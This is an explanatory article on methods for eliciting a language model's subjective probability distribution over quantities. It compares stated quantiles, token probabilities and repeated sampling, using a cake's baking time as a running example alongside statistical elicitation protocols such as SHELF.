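# Eliciting a language model's subjective distribution over quantities and outcomes

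## What it means for a language model to expect a value

A subjective distribution is a set of probabilities that expresses how strongly someone expects each possible value of an unknown quantity, or each possible outcome of an event. A baker who has never seen a recipe may still think it is more likely to take 35 minutes to bake than 20, and far more likely to take 20 than 200. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) traces the view of probability as a personal degree of belief back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926. Statisticians use the word elicitation for drawing such a distribution out of a person and putting it into numbers.

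A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to compute which words are likely to follow a given passage. If a user asks how long to bake a cake, the model answers with one number, but it also assigned some probability to others. In *Had Enough of Experts?*, Selby, Spriestersbach and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model could stand in for an expert who has read much of the scientific literature. In February 2024 they knew of no earlier attempt to elicit a distribution from a model in that role. They were interested in this because data are often scarce and human experts are slow and expensive.

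It is an open question whether a program can expect anything the way a person does. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who ascribe degrees of confidence to a model mean it literally, and that such states plausibly exist, though the evidence is inconclusive. They also warn that current experiments may fail to measure these states even if they exist. Researchers can begin elicitation without settling this question. In practice, a model's subjective distribution means the probabilities that a researcher attributes to it, using a procedure that turns its output into a distribution. Such a procedure is called a readout, and two readouts can give different distributions for the same model and question.

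A cake's baking time is a convenient example. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked undergraduates to imagine a cake that had been in the oven for 35 minutes and predict how long it would need in total. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, put the same kind of question to OpenAI's GPT-4.

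### Writing a distribution down

A distribution over minutes can take several forms. A density is a curve, and the area under it between 30 and 40 is the probability that the time lies between 30 and 40 minutes. Quantiles are cut points, with a quarter of the probability below the 25% quantile and half below the 50% quantile, or median. The 25% and 75% quantiles are the quartiles. A named family is a formula with a few parameters, such as the normal distribution with its mean and standard deviation. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, let language models pick the family for 178 statistics from public datasets. The models picked only the normal, the beta (for proportions) and the log-normal (for positive quantities with a long upper tail).

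Suppose a log-normal distribution has a median of 42 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.38 on the logarithmic scale, both invented numbers. Its quartiles are about 32 and 54 minutes, and 95% of its probability lies between 20 and 88. A normal distribution with the same quartiles puts 95% between about 12 and 75. The quartiles alone therefore don't determine the tails, which also depend on the chosen family of distributions. In *Expert elicitation*, Oakley counts getting from a few simple judgments to a full distribution among the main difficulties of elicitation.

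A distribution that someone holds before seeing the data at hand is a prior. After the data have changed it, it is a posterior. Bayes's rule connects them, here in the notation of Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*:

$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(y)}$$

The unknown is $\theta$, the data are $y$, and the likelihood $p(y \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the data if $\theta$ were the true value. The denominator only makes the results add up to 1.

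In the cake question, the unknown is the total baking time and the data are the 35 minutes on the timer. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assume that a visitor is equally likely to look in at any moment during baking. The likelihood is then 1 divided by the total time, or zero if the total is shorter than 35 minutes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the prior probability is 50% for a total of 30 minutes, 30% for 40 minutes and 20% for 60 minutes. A total of 30 minutes is impossible because the cake has already baked for 35. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives weights of 0.30/40 = 0.0075 for 40 minutes and 0.20/60 = 0.0033 for 60 minutes, which rescale to 69% and 31%.

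### How a model produces a number

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a numeral may take one token or several. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A program then draws one token, appends it to the text, and the model computes the next set. Temperature is a setting that acts between the scores and the draw. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of that token is

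$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In an invented example, the model gives "35" a probability of 0.60, "40" a probability of 0.30 and "45" a probability of 0.10. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most probable token. A temperature of 1, which Zhu and Griffiths used, is therefore the right setting for sampling from the model's own probabilities.

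A base model has only learned to continue text, so getting a baking time from it takes a passage where the time would come next, such as a recipe that breaks off after "Bake for". An instruction-tuned model, which is a base model trained further to follow instructions, will answer a plain question. That training also changes the probabilities, so a distribution from one version may not describe the other.

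### Three readouts of the same cake

The most direct way to read out a model's distribution is to ask for it. Many papers call the resulting stated distribution "verbalized". For example, a model asked for the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles of a cake's baking time might write 24, 32, 38, 47 and 65 minutes. One call yields the whole distribution, and the model generates the numbers as it does any other text.

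To get the token distribution, the researcher prompts the model for a single number of minutes and records the probability it assigns to each possible answer, rather than sampling one. If "35" is split into the tokens "3" and "5", its probability is the probability of "3" multiplied by the probability of "5" given "3". This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider gives.

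A researcher can build the sampled distribution from the model's answers alone, by sending the same prompt many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and counting how many replies give 30, how many give 35, and so on. When the model replies at once with a bare number and the temperature is 1, the counts estimate the token distribution, with some noise. When the model writes out some reasoning first, the text before the number differs from call to call, so the counts match the token distribution less closely.

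Grouped into three ranges, the results might look like this (invented figures, with 200 calls for the sampled distribution):

| Baking time | Stated | Token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 30 to 45 minutes | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Over 45 minutes | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A common measure of how far two such columns differ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

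$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The stated and token columns differ by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, so their distance is 0.20. This is also the largest difference between the two columns in the probability of any event built from these ranges. It occurs for 30 to 45 minutes, where the probability is 0.20 higher in the token column.

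The token and sampled columns are 0.03 apart, which is about what chance alone produces with 200 calls and three ranges. A small distance between a sampled distribution and another distribution may therefore be due to chance. The measure also does not account for how far apart the values are. If one model always answers 35 and another always answers 36, their distance in one-minute steps is 1, the same as if the second model always answered 90.

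### Variation, uncertainty and the spread of answers

The question "How long does a cake bake?" can be read as a request for either of two distributions, and counting answers gives a third. People easily confuse them because all three are spreads in minutes around some middle value.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected 619 cake baking times from a recipe website and found a distribution too irregular for any simple formula to fit. More knowledge does not shrink this spread, because different cakes, such as a sponge and a fruit cake, need different times.

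The average baking time over all the recipes on a site is a single fixed number, so a distribution for it expresses only someone's uncertainty about its value. O'Hagan stresses that the quantities in an expert elicitation are nearly always of this kind. Each has one true value, so there is no sample of values to plot.

Uncertainty about an average can be much smaller than the variation between individual cases. Suppose nearly all cakes take between 20 and 90 minutes, with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 18. If someone averages the times from 144 random recipes, the standard error is 18/√144 = 1.5 minutes, so a margin of two standard errors places the overall average within 3 minutes of their result. With 576 recipes the margin falls to 1.5 minutes, but individual cakes still range from 20 to 90. A prediction for a single unseen cake combines both sources of uncertainty. With 144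 recipes, its standard deviation is √(18² + 1.5²), or about 18.1 minutes, nearly all of which comes from the variation between cakes.

Suppose that a model answers the same question 100 times, giving 35 on 96 calls and 40 on the other four. The standard deviation of its answers is about 1 minute, which describes the model's behavior under one prompt. An analyst who read it as variation would conclude that all cakes take about the same time to bake, and one who read it as uncertainty would conclude that the model knows the average more precisely than 144 recipes can reveal it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that instruction-tuned models often repeat one answer on almost every call.

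The prompt has to specify which distribution the model should give. "The baking time of one cake recipe picked at random from this site" varies from recipe to recipe, while "the average baking time of all cake recipes on this site" is a fixed value. Renda and colleagues ask for distributions over fixed values, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in the blood. If a model replied with the range of individual adults' weights, its distribution would be far too wide, even if it described individuals accurately.

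Software for human experts also keeps the two apart. *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework* (Oakley, 2024) documents a package with separate functions for beliefs about a whole population distribution. An expert can also be unsure how much the cases vary. To account for this, *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) fits one distribution to judgments about the population mean and another to judgments about the precision (1 divided by the variance).

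### What a text would say and what is true

A base model assigns probabilities to text. After "Bake for", its probabilities reflect how recipes continue. Recipe writers like round numbers, so the model can give 35 a much higher probability than 33 even if plenty of cakes are done at 33 minutes. Training rewards the model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not they were right.

For cakes the difference is small, and it is even smaller in the original study, where the "true" baking times are figures from recipes. The difference is larger for the reigns of the pharaohs, from the same study. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 undergraduates for the typical length of a reign, and the median answer was 30 years. The curve they fitted to the historical record has a median of roughly 16. To predict text well, a model should write something near 30 when continuing an essay by a student who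 had never looked up the figure, and something much lower when continuing a table in a reference work.

When Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 to make predictions about the pharaohs, its predictions were more appropriate than people's. So a model does not necessarily repeat a common human error. It may still repeat others, because its predictions depend heavily on the kind of text the prompt resembles and on what later training rewarded.

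All of this concerns a model's outputs, including the probabilities it computes for its next token. Whether the network's internal activity encodes a distribution over baking times is a separate question, which researchers study with other tools, such as small classifiers trained on the activations. Zhu and Griffiths note some evidence that models trained to predict the next word can encode the distribution that generated their input. But information that a classifier can extract from a network may have no effect on the model's answers.

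### How statisticians question human experts

Statisticians have been eliciting probability distributions from people for decades, and they rarely do it without a structured protocol. A widely known one is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a package of documents, templates and software by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. A new version of its R package came out in April 2026. In SHELF, a facilitator leads a group of perhaps four to eight experts, who first agree on an exact definition of the quantity.

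Each expert then privately writes down a lower and an upper bound, chosen so that they would be very surprised if the true value fell outside them. Next they write down the median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and then the quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. The experts compare and discuss their figures, then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. The facilitator fits a curve to the judgments they agreed on.

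In a 2014 workshop that O'Hagan describes, five experts judged how the rate of long-term illness among people over 85 in the UK would change by 2035. They rejected the first curve because it was symmetric and their judgments were not.

People adjust too little from any number already in their heads, so the facilitator suggests none and asks for bounds first, which pushes the experts to consider extremes before they settle on a middle value. The protocol relies on quartiles because people handle 95% intervals badly. In some studies, as few as 65% of such intervals contained the true value. O'Hagan once asked trainees for the longest time a taxi ride to Heathrow might take. Their first answer averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked for a bound they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of.

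Much of this carries over to a language model. The exact definition matters just as much, and it still makes sense to ask for quantiles. A model doesn't need the statistics training that took up part of the morning in the 2014 workshop, because Selby and colleagues found that ChatGPT 3.5 already knew SHELF and most standard families of distributions. The rule against suggesting numbers is based on human psychology, so whether it applies to a model has to be tested, but it is easy to follow in the meantime.

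Other parts of expert elicitation have no obvious counterpart for a language model. One can check a human expert's credentials, but the makers of closed models do not publish the training text, so it is hard to tell whether that text already included the data that the model's prior is supposed to precede. A hundred calls to one model also do not amount to a panel of a hundred experts, because every answer comes from the same network and training.

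## Asking the model to state a distribution

To get a stated distribution, a researcher defines a quantity, chooses a format for the answer, extracts the numbers from the model's reply, fits a curve to them and checks the curve. The method suits models that follow instructions. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behavior, compared stated distributions with token probabilities. Every instruction-tuned model in the comparison scored much better with stated distributions, so the benchmark uses token probabilities only for base models.

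### Defining the question

The question must specify the quantity, the population, the date and the unit. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 400 population statistics. One sample question asks what percentage of Americans answered "yes" in 2017–2018 to having smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their life, which leaves little room for interpretation. Another asks for the percentage of people from Germany who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", without giving a cutoff score. Most of the unusable replies in the study were refusals or requests for clarification.

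To keep uncertainty apart from variation, Renda and colleagues told the models in all three of their prompts to express uncertainty about the population-level parameter only. A researcher who wants the variation between cakes needs the opposite instruction. For example:

> Suppose I pick a recipe at random from all the cake recipes on the website named below, as of 1 October 2026. Reply with only the five values, in minutes, that its baking time has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below.

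The model should answer in numbers because models interpret probability words differently. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to translate eleven such words into numbers from 0 to 100. The models put "possible" at about 51 on average, compared with about 37 for people, and disagreed about it more than about any other word. In preliminary tests, some models reversed the scale and gave higher numbers to less likely events, so the final prompts explained what 0, 50 and 100 meant.

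### Choosing an answer format

The table shows how a model might describe the same invented distribution of baking times in four formats.

| Format | Example reply (minutes) | What the reply leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 38 and 12 | The shape, including any skew |
| Five quantiles | 24, 29, 35, 43, 60 | Separate peaks, and the tails beyond 24 and 60 |
| Probabilities for ranges | Under 30: 0.28; 30 to 45: 0.52; over 45: 0.20 | How the probability is spread within each range |
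| List of example values | 30, 35, 35, 40, 50 | Any dependable probabilities |

**Mean and standard deviation.** These two numbers fully determine a normal distribution. For a lognormal one, the analyst has to convert them. If the model states a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, the parameters on the logarithmic scale are

$$\sigma^2 = \ln\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{m^2}\right), \qquad \mu = \ln m - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

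An example in Renda and colleagues' own prompt shows how easily this format goes wrong. It models the average annual revenue of small businesses in a region as lognormal, with a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 150, in thousands of dollars. That distribution has a median of about 214 and a peak at about 158. The prompt describes the mean as the "most likely value", but the most likely value is the peak. A model that takes the description literally will report the peak instead of the mean, and the analyst will then fit the wrong curve.

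**Quantiles.** Five quantiles can show skew, and each has a definition the model can apply directly. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitation for clinical trials, lists these clear definitions as an advantage with human experts. It also finds that quantiles depend less on the facilitator's choices than histograms do, because the facilitator has to set a histogram's range and bins in advance.

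More extreme quantiles, such as the 99.5% quantile, seem to add little to the 95% quantile. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for intervals around order-of-magnitude estimates, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. Its 90% intervals contained the true answer 63% of the time, its 95% intervals 59% and its 99% intervals 64%, so the requested level made almost no difference to coverage. Hobor and colleagues asked for only three numbers, a best value and the two ends of a 95% interval, but this format relies on the outer quantiles and doesn't specify whether the best value is a mean, a median or a peak.

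**Probabilities for ranges or outcomes.** A model that assigns probabilities to ranges can express a distribution with two peaks. If a website's recipes are mostly cupcakes that take 20 minutes and large cakes that take 55, the model can give most of the probability to two separate ranges, whereas a normal or lognormal curve fitted to quantiles would peak somewhere in between. Outcomes without an order, such as the destination of a trip, have no quantiles or means, so the model has to list them with their probabilities. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a single reply in this format covered 34 or 35 destinations. When the model chose one destination per call, 300 calls produced only two different ones.

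Prompts for this format usually set arithmetic rules for the probabilities. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) gives the instructions used with GPT-5-mini to predict answers to survey questions. The four probabilities must be non-negative and sum to exactly 1, and the model should avoid 0 and 1 unless the other answers are essentially impossible. The last instruction shifts probability toward unlikely answers, so it is unsuitable for testing whether the model assigns an outcome zero probability.

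A single probability gives the whole distribution for a yes-or-no event, but some researchers ask the model for several weighted estimates of that probability and average them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tests this format. In one example, a model judged how likely it was that an avid birdwatcher named Tomasz drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked directly. When asked for five weighted estimates, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted mean of 1.925%. The model wrote each value after seeing the earlier ones, so the five are not independent. A wide spread among them also does not make the event any more or less likely.

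Asking for several estimates with weights also gave worse results than asking for them without weights. It raised two measures of average error by 2.75 and 2.05 percentage points and widened the gap between answers to positively and negatively worded versions of the same problem by 3.88 points. Using the weights to average the estimates within a reply, instead of ignoring them, changed the results by less than 0.07 points, so the harm came from requesting the weights rather than from applying them.

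**A list of example values** looks like a sample, but its items depend on one another. When *Failure to Mix* (2025) had five models produce lists of ten zeros and ones, the lists usually contained exactly one "1", the expected number. Ten independent draws with a 10% chance each would contain exactly one only 39% of the time. The standard deviation of such a list therefore reflects how the model composes lists rather than its uncertainty about the quantity, so the format is useful mainly for finding out which values the model includes at all.

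### Extracting the numbers

Models sometimes answer a request for a distribution with advice on how to find one. To prevent this, Selby and colleagues gave the model an expert role that it had written itself, and required an answer that a program could read, such as "Beta(1, 1)". Renda and colleagues let the model reason first, then had it put each final number between labeled tags so that a program could ignore any other numbers in the reasoning.

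A reply can have the right format and still contain impossible numbers. Quantiles must be in increasing order, standard deviations must be positive, and probabilities must sum to 1. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) asked for each distribution three times, discarded invalid replies, rescaled probabilities that did not sum to 1, and averaged the rest. Rescaling is harmless when the sum is 1.02, but a sum of 1.6 may mean the model rated each outcome separately, so asking again is safer.

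Discarding invalid replies can distort a comparison between prompts. With a limit of 2,000 reasoning tokens, DeepSeek-Reasoner ran out before answering 88.8% of Hobor and colleagues' questions. With a limit of 16,000, it answered all of them, but its median error rose from 5.9% to 24.2% because the few questions it had answered under the smaller limit were easier. Anyone comparing prompts should therefore report the share of invalid replies and compare errors on questions that received a valid reply under every prompt.

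Unit errors are the most dangerous because they still produce readable numbers. In their prompts, Renda and colleagues warn at length about two of them, one of which involves the lognormal distribution. Its parameters $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are on the logarithmic scale. If a model's median estimate is 30 dollars, it may write $\mu = 30$, which implies a median of $e^{30}$, or about 10 trillion dollars. The correct entry is $\ln 30$, about 3.4. The prompt tells the model to calculate $e^\mu$ and compare it with the intended median.

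The second error is writing millions out in full when the unit is already millions of dollars. If a typical company has raised $3.5 million, the answer should be 3.5, not 3,500,000. Even with instructions about units, Llama 3.1 8B made mistakes so large that its average error was orders of magnitude higher than the other models', and Renda and colleagues excluded it from their main analysis.

Errors of this size are easy to catch automatically. *LEAP* (2026), a forecasting method built on language models, discards any elicited mean more than four standard deviations from a prior estimated from data, since the likely causes are a wrong unit, an outdated value or a confusion between two assets. The rule needs a trustworthy prior and misses smaller errors. Suppose a model's log-scale standard deviation for a cake is 0.33, but it reports the variance, 0.11, instead. With a median of 35 minutes,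 the 95% quantile then falls from 60 minutes to 42, which still looks plausible. Asking for quantiles in minutes avoids this problem because the analyst computes the log-scale parameters.

### From quantiles to a curve

Take a stated median of 35 minutes and a 95% quantile of 60. If the baking time has a lognormal distribution, its logarithm has a normal one. The median on the logarithmic scale is also the mean there, so

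$$\mu = \ln 35 \approx 3.56$$

In a normal distribution, 95% of the probability lies below the point 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The distance between ln 35 and ln 60 must therefore equal 1.645 standard deviations:

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 60 - \ln 35}{1.645} = \frac{\ln(60/35)}{1.645} \approx 0.33$$

A lognormal curve can fit any two quantiles exactly, so a third is needed to check whether the lognormal was a good choice. The curve is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, so the ratio of the median to the 5% quantile equals the ratio of 60 to the median. This puts the 5% quantile at 35 × 35/60, or 20.4 minutes. The model in the table above stated 24 minutes, but the fitted curve gives a probability of about 12%, rather than 5%, to times below that. The quartiles agree much better, at 28.1 and 43.7 minutes against the stated 29 and 43, so the poor fit is in the lower tail.

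An alternative is to fit all five quantiles at once and accept small misses everywhere. SHELF's *fitdist*, a function in the software package for human experts, does this by least squares on the cumulative probabilities. If $x_i$ is a stated quantile, $p_i$ its stated probability and $F$ the cumulative distribution function of the curve, which gives the probability below each value, the function searches for the parameters that minimize

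$$\sum_i \left(F(x_i) - p_i\right)^2$$

For the cake this gives a median of 35.3 minutes and a log-scale standard deviation of about 0.28.

| Probability below | Stated | Fit to two quantiles | Least-squares fit to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 20.4 | 22.3 |
| 25% | 29 | 28.1 | 29.3 |
| 50% | 35 | 35.0 | 35.3 |
| 75% | 43 | 43.7 | 42.7 |
| 95% | 60 | 60.0 | 56.0 |

The least-squares curve is closer in the lower tail but too thin in the upper tail, with 3% of the probability above 60 minutes instead of 5%. Which curve is better depends on its purpose. Someone deciding how long to reserve an oven cares about the upper tail and should prefer the first curve.

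The quantity's limits determine which curves can be fitted. Without limits, SHELF fits only the normal distribution and the Student-*t*, which has heavier tails. With a lower limit it also fits the lognormal and the gamma, and with both limits it adds a beta distribution scaled to the interval between them. The lower limit need not be zero. A lognormal curve that starts at about 15.4 minutes, with a log-scale standard deviation of 0.50, matches all five stated values for the cake to within half a minute. But it also makes any time under 15.4 minutes impossible, which is wrong if the website includes cupcakes that take 12 minutes.

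A close fit is weak evidence when there are few quantiles. *Fit distributions to elicited probabilities*, the function's documentation, notes that with only three judgments the skew-normal distribution will probably fit best, simply because it has three parameters.

The last step is to compare the curve with the original answers. In SHELF's introductory example, the stated quartiles are 25, 30 and 40, and the quantity lies between 0 and 100. The fitted beta distribution puts 28.3% of the probability below 25 instead of 25%, a difference the tutorial treats as acceptable. With one more call, the researcher can also check a model's answers by asking, in a fresh conversation, for the probability that the time is under 24 minutes. If the model says 20% when its stated 5% quantile was 24, the two formats have given different distributions, and no curve can match both answers.

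### Whether wording changes the answer

Renda and colleagues compared asking for a distribution's parameters directly, for five quantiles, and for a mean and standard deviation. They also varied the system prompt (the general instructions placed before the question) and either the temperature or the reasoning effort, which sets how much a model reasons before it answers. They tested o4-mini, which reasons before answering, and GPT-4o, which does not. None of these changes made much difference to performance. Hobor and colleagues describe the same benchmark as showing modest gains from different elicitation strategies, which is more favorable than Renda and colleagues' own conclusion.

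Hobor and colleagues reached a similar result on reasoning effort with newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Effort significantly affected the quality of the estimates in four of nine reasoning models, but not in a consistent direction, partly because some of them answered fewer questions at low effort.

These results are averages over many questions, so two prompts can score equally well overall and still give different distributions for a particular cake. Renda and colleagues' three formats also shared most of their instructions, including the sentence about uncertainty and the warning about millions, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a prompt omits those instructions.

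Wording mattered more in other experiments, which changed what the prompt said about the problem. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height elsewhere. Adding a warning that many functions could still fit the points made the predictions spread out, mostly where they should, in the regions where the points constrained the curve least. A control warning about color, texture and smell in food descriptions left the predictions close to those from the neutral prompt. Naming the wrong type of function pulled the predictions away from the correct shape.

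The effect of the warning shrank when the model predicted all the heights in one reply instead of one per call. Lei and Cooper measured the spread of repeated single answers, so their experiment does not show that a model would also write wider quantiles after such a warning, but it is a reason to test both versions of a prompt.

Stated probabilities show some of the same sensitivity. Jhang asked models for the probabilities of two statements and of their combination. In four model configurations, the probability of the combination relative to that of the less likely statement was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher when the models gave the probabilities in separate calls than when they gave them all in one reply. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), asking for likelihoods before priors raised the priors that GPT-4o stated and slightly lowered those of Claude 3.7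 Sonnet. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) presented the same new information either as something the model had learned or as something "someone said". Presenting it as learned moved the stated probabilities 2.0 to 8.9 points further in the expected direction in 13 of 15 configurations.

A difference between the answers to two prompts is hard to interpret without knowing how much the answers to one prompt vary. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) reports both figures for stated probabilities on four datasets. Telling the models that the scoring rule would be mean squared error changed their answers by a root-mean-square difference of 0.123, while repeated answers to the standard prompt had a standard deviation of 0.097. Two single answers to the same prompt would differ by about 1.4 times that standard deviation, or 0.14, by chance. If the comparison used single answers, the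 overall change is no larger than this chance variation. For Llama, however, the change was 0.218 with the same variation between repeated answers, so the rewording did affect that model.

A researcher can average over different wordings when the wording affects the answer. *AutoElicit* (2024), a method for obtaining priors for the coefficients of linear models, asks for a mean and a standard deviation under 100 different descriptions of the task and mixes the 100 normal distributions with equal weight. The variance of the mixture is the average of the stated variances plus the variance of the stated means. Suppose one wording gives a mean baking time of 35 minutes and another gives 45, each with a standard deviation of 4. The mixture has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of √(16 + 25), or about 6.4 minutes. More than half of its variance comes from the disagreement between the two wordings,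 which a single reply would not have revealed.

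## Reading the distribution from token probabilities

The model computes token probabilities anyway, so reading the distribution from them doesn't require asking the model for quantiles or fitting a curve to those quantiles. The method works best when the number comes first in the reply.

### The probability of a number

Suppose a prompt asks for a whole number of minutes and nothing else, and the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) gives every digit its own token. In an invented example, the model gives "3" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "5" a probability of 0.6 after "3", and the end marker a probability of 0.98 after "35". The end marker is the token that closes the reply. The probability of the answer 35 is the product:

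$$P(35) = P(3)\,P(5 \mid 3)\,P(\text{end} \mid 35) = 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.98 = 0.294$$

Without the end marker, the product is 0.30, which is the probability that the reply begins with "35", so it also counts replies such as 350 and 35.5. The difference is small here, but it can be much larger for shorter numbers. The first digit "3" has a probability of 0.5, and nearly all of that comes from the numbers 30 to 39. If the end marker has a probability of 0.001 after "3", the answer 3 has a probability of 0.0005.

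Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) studied games in which a model picks a number from 0 to 30, in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*. They counted a single digit as an answer only if the reply ended right after it, so that the probability of "20" was not counted toward "2".

A base model that continues a recipe rarely stops after the number. It writes "minutes" or starts a new line, so the researcher can treat any token that cannot extend the number as an end marker and add up the probabilities of all such tokens. A hyphen does not qualify, because "35-40" is a range, and a period is ambiguous because it may start a decimal.

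Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can get the probability of the answer 35 without waiting for the model to generate it. They append "35" to the prompt, run the network once, and read the probability of each token given the ones before it. Repeating this procedure, called teacher forcing, for every whole number from 1 to 120 gives the full distribution of baking times. Software usually adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, because products of many small numbers become too small for a computer to store. For the answer 35, the logarithms are −0.693, −0.511 and −0.020, which add up to −1.224, and $e^{-1.224}$ is 0.294 again.

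The probabilities of all the numbers will add up to less than 1, because the model could also have replied with something else. If the probabilities of the numbers from 1 to 120 add up to 0.97, dividing each by 0.97 changes little. If they add up to 0.30, the model would usually have given another kind of reply, and the distribution describes only the minority of replies that are bare numbers.

### From digits to a density

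Whole minutes are precise enough for a cake, but other quantities need decimals. Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) showed how to get a density from digit probabilities in *LLM Processes*. They gave open models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral a list of points on a curve, sometimes with a sentence about what the numbers meant, and read out a distribution for the curve's height at another point.

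Their method divides the number line into bins of width $10^{-n}$, where $n$ is the number of decimals. With one decimal, every number from 1.0 up to but not including 1.1 begins with the characters "1.0", so the probability of that bin is

$$\Pr(1.0 \le y < 1.1) = p(1)\;p(.\mid 1)\;p(0 \mid 1.)$$

Dividing this probability by the bin's width gives the density, assuming the probability is spread evenly within the bin. If the bin from 35.2 to 35.3 minutes has a probability of 0.02, the density there is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 per minute.

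Requeima and colleagues also put a terminal token, such as a line break, after every value in the prompt. The model then tends to end its own number the same way, so the probability of "12" followed by the terminal token no longer includes 120 to 129 or 1,200 to 1,299. An earlier method, LLMTime, rescaled the data to remove decimal points. Requeima and colleagues kept the original values because they suspected that their scale carries useful information about the quantity.

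Requeima and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their method. The probability of "12" plus the terminal token need not equal the probability that the model gives to everything between 12 and 13. If the model sometimes writes 12.5, that answer's probability is missing from the total. It is also unclear which values a written 12 stands for. Their bin runs from 12 to 13, but people who round to the nearest whole number write 12 for anything from 11.5 to 12.5. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the second interpretation, treating a reported 1.2 as a value from 1.15 up to 1.25. For a cake timed in whole minutes, the choice of interpretation shifts the entire distribution by half a minute.

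To check the method, Requeima and colleagues drew 1,000 answers at each target point, sorted them into the same bins and plotted them next to the distribution from token probabilities. They called the two "visually similar" on three test curves. A numerical comparison would have been more informative. With 1,000 draws, the standard error for a bin with a probability of 0.294 is about 0.014, so a difference of five percentage points would have been easy to detect. The models in these plots were continuing a list of numbers, and an instruction-tuned model answering a question in words may behave differently.

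How closely samples match the token probabilities depends on the sampling settings. Many programs use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of $p$. This removes unlikely answers from the samples, even though they still appear in the token distribution. Requeima and colleagues computed their probabilities with a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1, which keeps every token. They sometimes saw extreme values when they sampled with these settings.

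Computing token probabilities is also much faster than sampling when the researcher only needs the probability of a few known values. In one test with Llama 2 7B and 40 target points, drawing the samples took 81 seconds, while computing the probabilities of the true values took one second.

### Tails and quantiles

Yan and colleagues show that we can compute the probability that a cake takes more than 35 minutes to bake from the model's digit probabilities at each position in 35, without adding up the probabilities of 36, 37, 38 and so on. They write every number with the same number of digits, adding leading zeros where necessary, so the numbers need no end marker. At each position, they rescale the probabilities of the ten digits to add up to 1.

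Suppose baking times have two digits, and the model gives these invented probabilities:

| Position | Smaller digits | The digit in 35 | Larger digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Second digit, after "3" | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

A number is above 35 if its first digit is larger than 3, or if its first digit is 3 and its second is larger than 5. The probability is therefore 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.475.

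The same table gives the median. Numbers below 30 have a total probability of 0.15 and numbers below 40 have 0.65, so the median starts with 3. Reaching 0.50 takes another 0.35, which is 70% of the 0.50 in the thirties. Among the second digits after "3", the cumulative probability is 0.15 before "5" and 0.75 including it, so the median is 35. Any other quantile can be found the same way, one digit at a time.

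Calculating the probability of an interval requires the digits of both its ends. Yan and colleagues give the example of the interval from 237 to 684, which contains 448 whole numbers. All three-digit numbers starting with 3, 4 or 5 are inside it, so their combined probability is the sum of the probabilities of those first digits. Later digits matter only for numbers that start with 2 or 6.

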